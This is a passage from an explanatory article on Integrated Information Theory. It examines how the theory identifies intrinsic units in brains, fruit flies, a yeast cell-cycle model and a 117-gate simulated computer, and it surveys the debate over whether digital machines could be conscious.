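The closure rules don't require the parts of a system to act on one another. Two unconnected memory cells are closed both together and separately, but the pair has a φs of 0. The rules also allow any number of states and overlapping levels. Marshall and colleagues attribute such differences to purpose, since closure and prediction are used to find good descriptions of a system, whereas their own aim is to find what exists for itself. That seems right for computational mechanics and the work by Rosas and colleagues, but it doesn't apply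 to information closure theory, which is also a theory of consciousness and so a direct rival to IIT.

One could also combine the rules by allowing only closed macro units as candidates for the highest φs. This would remove the problem that many macro units have memory. It would also change the result for the AND gates. The only closed two-state unit is "match", with a φs of 0.004, so the two separate gates would have the highest φs, at 0.005.

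But exact closure is as fragile as a maximum. If A's chance of turning on when only B is on were 6.1% instead of 6%, neither "match" nor the three-state grouping that merges "only A on" with "only B on" would be closed. A scientist can tolerate a small failure of closure, since the description's predictions are still almost as good. A theory that used closure to decide which units exist would need a threshold for how large a failure is acceptable.

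## What is known about the units of brains, cells and computers

Nobody has yet identified the intrinsic units of a real system. IIT's proponents have offered a conjecture about the brain's units, but researchers can compare it only loosely with recordings. The proponents have done exact calculations for yeast cells and a simple computer, but on models made of on-or-off components.

### Minicolumns and 30 milliseconds

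In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues suggest minicolumns with 30-millisecond updates only as an illustration of what the brain's units might be. They do not calculate either the minicolumns or the 30 milliseconds. Another paper from Tononi's group, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024), draws the main complex at the grain of individual neurons. A minicolumn contains around a hundred neurons, so the two pictures differ greatly in the number of units.

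The 30-millisecond figure comes from estimates of how close together in time two stimuli must be to seem simultaneous, and how fast a stimulus must change to look static. Marshall and colleagues cite Peter White's 2018 article "Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?" for these limits.

This is weak evidence for the length of an update, partly because the limits aren't fixed. Leung and Tsuchiya point out that, in humans, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady varies with the light's size and intensity and with how much else the person has to perceive. A slow response in the eye could also blur a flicker before any signal reached the cortex.

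Under the 2026 definition of a macro unit, a unit's state at every moment depends on a sliding window of the most recent 30 milliseconds, so time isn't divided into frames. Suppose two flashes are 20 milliseconds apart. For the first 20 milliseconds the window contains only the first flash, for the next 10 it contains both, and for the last 20 it contains only the second. Whether the unit's state distinguishes these periods depends on its mapping, so a 30-millisecond update doesn't by itself imply that the flashes look simultaneous.

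### Changes that should go unnoticed

Marshall and colleagues predict from the theory that experience changes only when an intrinsic unit switches between its two states. Suppose a minicolumn of 100 neurons counts as on if at least 40 of them fire within 30 milliseconds. A rise from 45 to 90 firing neurons should leave the person's experience exactly the same, but a rise from 39 to 40 should change it. Shifting spikes within the window should also make no difference to experience, even if it affects what other neurons do afterwards.

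Two-state minicolumns could support a finely graded experience, such as seeing a light brighten smoothly. A patch of cortex contains many minicolumns, and if they had different thresholds, they would switch on one after another as the light brightened.

To test the prediction, an experimenter could stimulate a patch of cortex precisely enough to change the firing within a minicolumn without switching its state, and compare the person's reports with those after an equally large change that does switch it. But it is hard to know which changes switch the state. Recorded in steps of one millisecond, 100 neurons can go through 2^3000 different sequences in 30 milliseconds, and the theory allows almost any division of these into "on" and "off". If the person noticed a change that should have been unnoticeable, a defender of IIT could say that the experimenter had divided the sequences wrongly,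 or that the change might have switched a unit elsewhere in the brain. If the person noticed nothing, most other theories could explain that too.

The prediction can therefore be tested only if someone works out the mapping beforehand, and nobody can do the necessary calculation for brain tissue. *Intrinsic units* contains simulations but no experiment of this kind. The perturbational complexity index can't help test the prediction, because it involves no choice of units.

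### Time steps in fly brains

A less demanding test is whether integrated information peaks at a time step that matches experience. Leung and Tsuchiya's 2022 study of fruit flies was, to their knowledge, the first to apply IIT directly to neural data in search of such a time step. Φ did not peak at an intermediate step, but the ratio of Φ between waking and anaesthetised flies did when Leung and Tsuchiya skipped the intervening states instead of averaging them.

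They used the ratio because Φ changed similarly with the time step whether the flies were awake or anaesthetised. This suggested the trend came partly from the method, and dividing one value by the other might cancel it. An earlier analysis of the same flies, *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, found that Φ was lower under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13.

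With the skipping method, the ratio seemed by eye to peak at 8 to 16 milliseconds, but the fitted curve peaked at about 5. The peak is statistically clear but shallow. The logarithm of the ratio on the fitted curve rises only from 0.43 at one millisecond to 0.49 at the peak.

Five milliseconds is close to the time a signal takes to travel along an axon from one neuron to another. It is well below the length of each flicker, about 18 milliseconds, at the rate where a fly's eye stops registering separate flashes. The peak may therefore reflect how fast signals travel between neurons more than the timescale of any experience. The 18-millisecond figure comes from electrical recordings of the eye, and Leung and Tsuchiya knew of no behavioural test that confirmed it.

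They also used simulations to test whether the limitations of their data could have hidden a peak in Φ. In their simulated pair of signals, which affected each other after a delay of ten time steps, they varied the delay at random between nine and eleven steps, so that the pair no longer depended on a single past moment. Φ still peaked at ten steps, but with the skipping method its highest value fell from about 0.13 to 0.025. The peak also stayed in place when they added a third signal and left it out of the analysis.

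The many delays in real brains could make a peak in integrated information too blurred to see. Leung and Tsuchiya mention statistical models of monkey recordings that predict present activity from the previous 10 to 20 values, spaced 5 milliseconds apart, and so use activity up to a tenth of a second old. The fly results are therefore compatible with IIT's claim that one time step has the highest integrated information, but they support it only weakly.

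The electrodes were too coarse to compare neurons with groups of neurons. In 2026, *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia* looked for large-scale patterns in brain activity with a different measure of emergence. The patterns seemed to involve the back of the cortex more in conscious states and the front more in deep anaesthesia, but the sample was modest, participants varied a lot, and the differences between individual regions weren't statistically significant. The patterns were also spread across regions instead of forming local clusters. That fits poorly with the idea that neighbouring neurons act as units, although the measure wasn't designed to find IIT's units.

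### The yeast cell cycle

Biologists' models of some processes in cells are small enough to search exactly. In their 2018 paper on black-boxing, Marshall and colleagues searched a model of cell division in fission yeast. The model has nine on-or-off components, which stand for proteins, and each turns on or off depending on a weighted sum of its inputs. One component, SK, receives no signals from the others, so they treated it as background. When SK switches on while the network is at rest, the other eight components go through a sequence of nine states that ends at rest again. Marshall and colleagues analysed eight of these states and left out the one that nothing within the eight components could have caused.

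They divided the eight components into black boxes in all 4,140 possible ways. For each grouping they tried every choice of output component, about ten combinations on average, and update lengths of two, three and four steps. They calculated the IIT 3.0 version of Φ for each of the resulting 124,176 descriptions in all eight states. Φ was above zero in 2,224 of these 993,408 cases, or 0.22%.

They found 33 distinct local maxima among these. Most were short-lived and occurred in 2.5 of the eight states on average. Five persisted through the whole cycle. One was the original network of eight separate components. The other four grouped the components into two or three boxes, with updates of three steps in one case and four in the others. In all four, the protein Slp1 was the output of one of the boxes. Marshall and colleagues suggest that Slp1 helps hold the network together over longer periods,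 a role that isn't apparent from its one-step interactions.

That is a useful hypothesis about yeast, but it doesn't identify the cell's intrinsic units. Identifying them would require a description with a higher Φ than all the overlapping ones, and the paper doesn't claim that any grouping has a higher Φ than the eight separate components. The search also left out boxes with more than one output and systems whose boxes update at different speeds, both of which the 2026 criterion allows.

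The 2026 formula for φs changes the result more drastically. The model's components follow their rules without error, so every set of them has a φs of 0. No group could then qualify as a macro unit, and the model would have no complex at any grain. Proteins in a living yeast cell are noisier, so this result applies only to the model.

### A computer that simulates four gates

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch conjectured that a computer, even one running a detailed simulation of a human brain, would break up into many tiny complexes with low Φ, each updating at the speed of the computer's clock. Their reason was that each component in a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs.

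In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues tested this on a computer small enough to analyse. The computer simulates a target network of four logic gates called P, Q, R and S. It has 117 gates. Some store the target's rules as a program, some hold the simulated state, a selector uses the two to look up the next state, and a clock controls when the stored state changes. The computer takes eight updates to work out each step of the target, and it reproduces the target's sequence of states.

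Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, summarise the results:

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gates | 4 | 117 |
| φs of the whole | Above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | One, containing all four gates | 24, each with a Φ of 6 or less |
| Effect of simulating a different target | The new target has a very different cause–effect structure | The computer's structures stay simple and much the same |

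The small complexes include the clock and memory registers. A clock usually drives the rest of a computer and receives no input from it, which under IIT would be enough to give the whole machine a φs of 0. For the last row of the table, Findlay and colleagues programmed the same computer to simulate a network with a different rule. They conclude that two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience, and that a computer could reproduce human behaviour, perhaps by simulating every neuron, without reproducing human experience.

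The computer might still form a large complex at a coarser grain, with registers or processing units as its units. Marshall and colleagues report that it doesn't match the target there either, because its intrinsic units don't correspond to the parts that carry out the simulation and because bottlenecks in the wiring prevent a complex with a high Φ. Their 2025 summary gives no numbers for this result. Even 100 gates can be grouped in more than 10^115 ways, which is too many to check, so the conclusion must be based on the design of the computer or on a selection of groupings.

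### From 117 gates to real machines

The calculation shows that, under IIT, systems that behave the same way can have very different values of Φ. Its conclusions about actual computers are less certain.

One reason is that the gates never make errors. The target's φs is therefore also 0 under the 2026 formula, and the contrast in the table disappears. Marshall and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that a system needs some indeterminism to have alternative states, and they propose adding noise to both systems in future work. Real gates occasionally fail, which matters in a large machine. If a gate made one error in a billion updates, the cap on its φs would be about a billionth of an ibit. But a billion such gates would all work correctly in only 37% of updates, which puts the cap for the whole set at 1.4 ibits. A machine made of near-perfect gates could therefore still be integrated, depending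 on its wiring.

The analysis also treats logic gates as the finest units. Tononi and Koch wrote in 2014 that one should analyse a computer's real physical components, such as transistors, and find the scale at which Φ is highest. Nobody did this for the 117-gate computer, which exists only as a model.

Marshall and colleagues argue that the design would still fragment however much it was enlarged. They restrict this conclusion to von Neumann computers, which fetch instructions and data from a memory through a central channel. Neuromorphic chips, whose many parts work in parallel like neurons, might support larger complexes, and the group proposes to analyse a model of one while it simulates a small target. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel interprets IIT more liberally, as implying that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious and that engineers could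 easily build far more conscious ones. The 24 small complexes are consistent with the first of these claims, at least under the 2023 formula.

A functionalist, who holds that consciousness depends on what a system does, can accept every number in the table and reject the conclusion. Albantakis expects the dispute to depend on which theory better explains human consciousness, not on how sophisticated AI systems become. Grain also matters to some functionalists. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) proposes that consciousness depends on a system's internal organisation at whichever level is relevant to consciousness. Digital machines lack that organisation if the relevant level is the chemistry of cells, but they might have it if the level is coarser.

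The AI researcher Murray Shanahan criticised IIT's view of computers in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) with a thought experiment about gradually replacing a person's neurons with electronic substitutes. If each substitute responds exactly as the neuron did, the person's behaviour never changes. Even if their consciousness faded, they would still insist that nothing had happened.

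IIT need not give the same result for this person as for the 117-gate computer, because the substitutes are connected to one another just as the neurons were. The result depends on whether each substitute can count as one unit, and the criterion for intrinsic units requires its parts to be integrated. A digital chip with error-free gates has a φs of 0 under the 2026 formula, so it would not count as a unit, and the person would have no complex once every neuron had been replaced by such a chip. A noisy analogue device with the same inputs and outputs might count as one.
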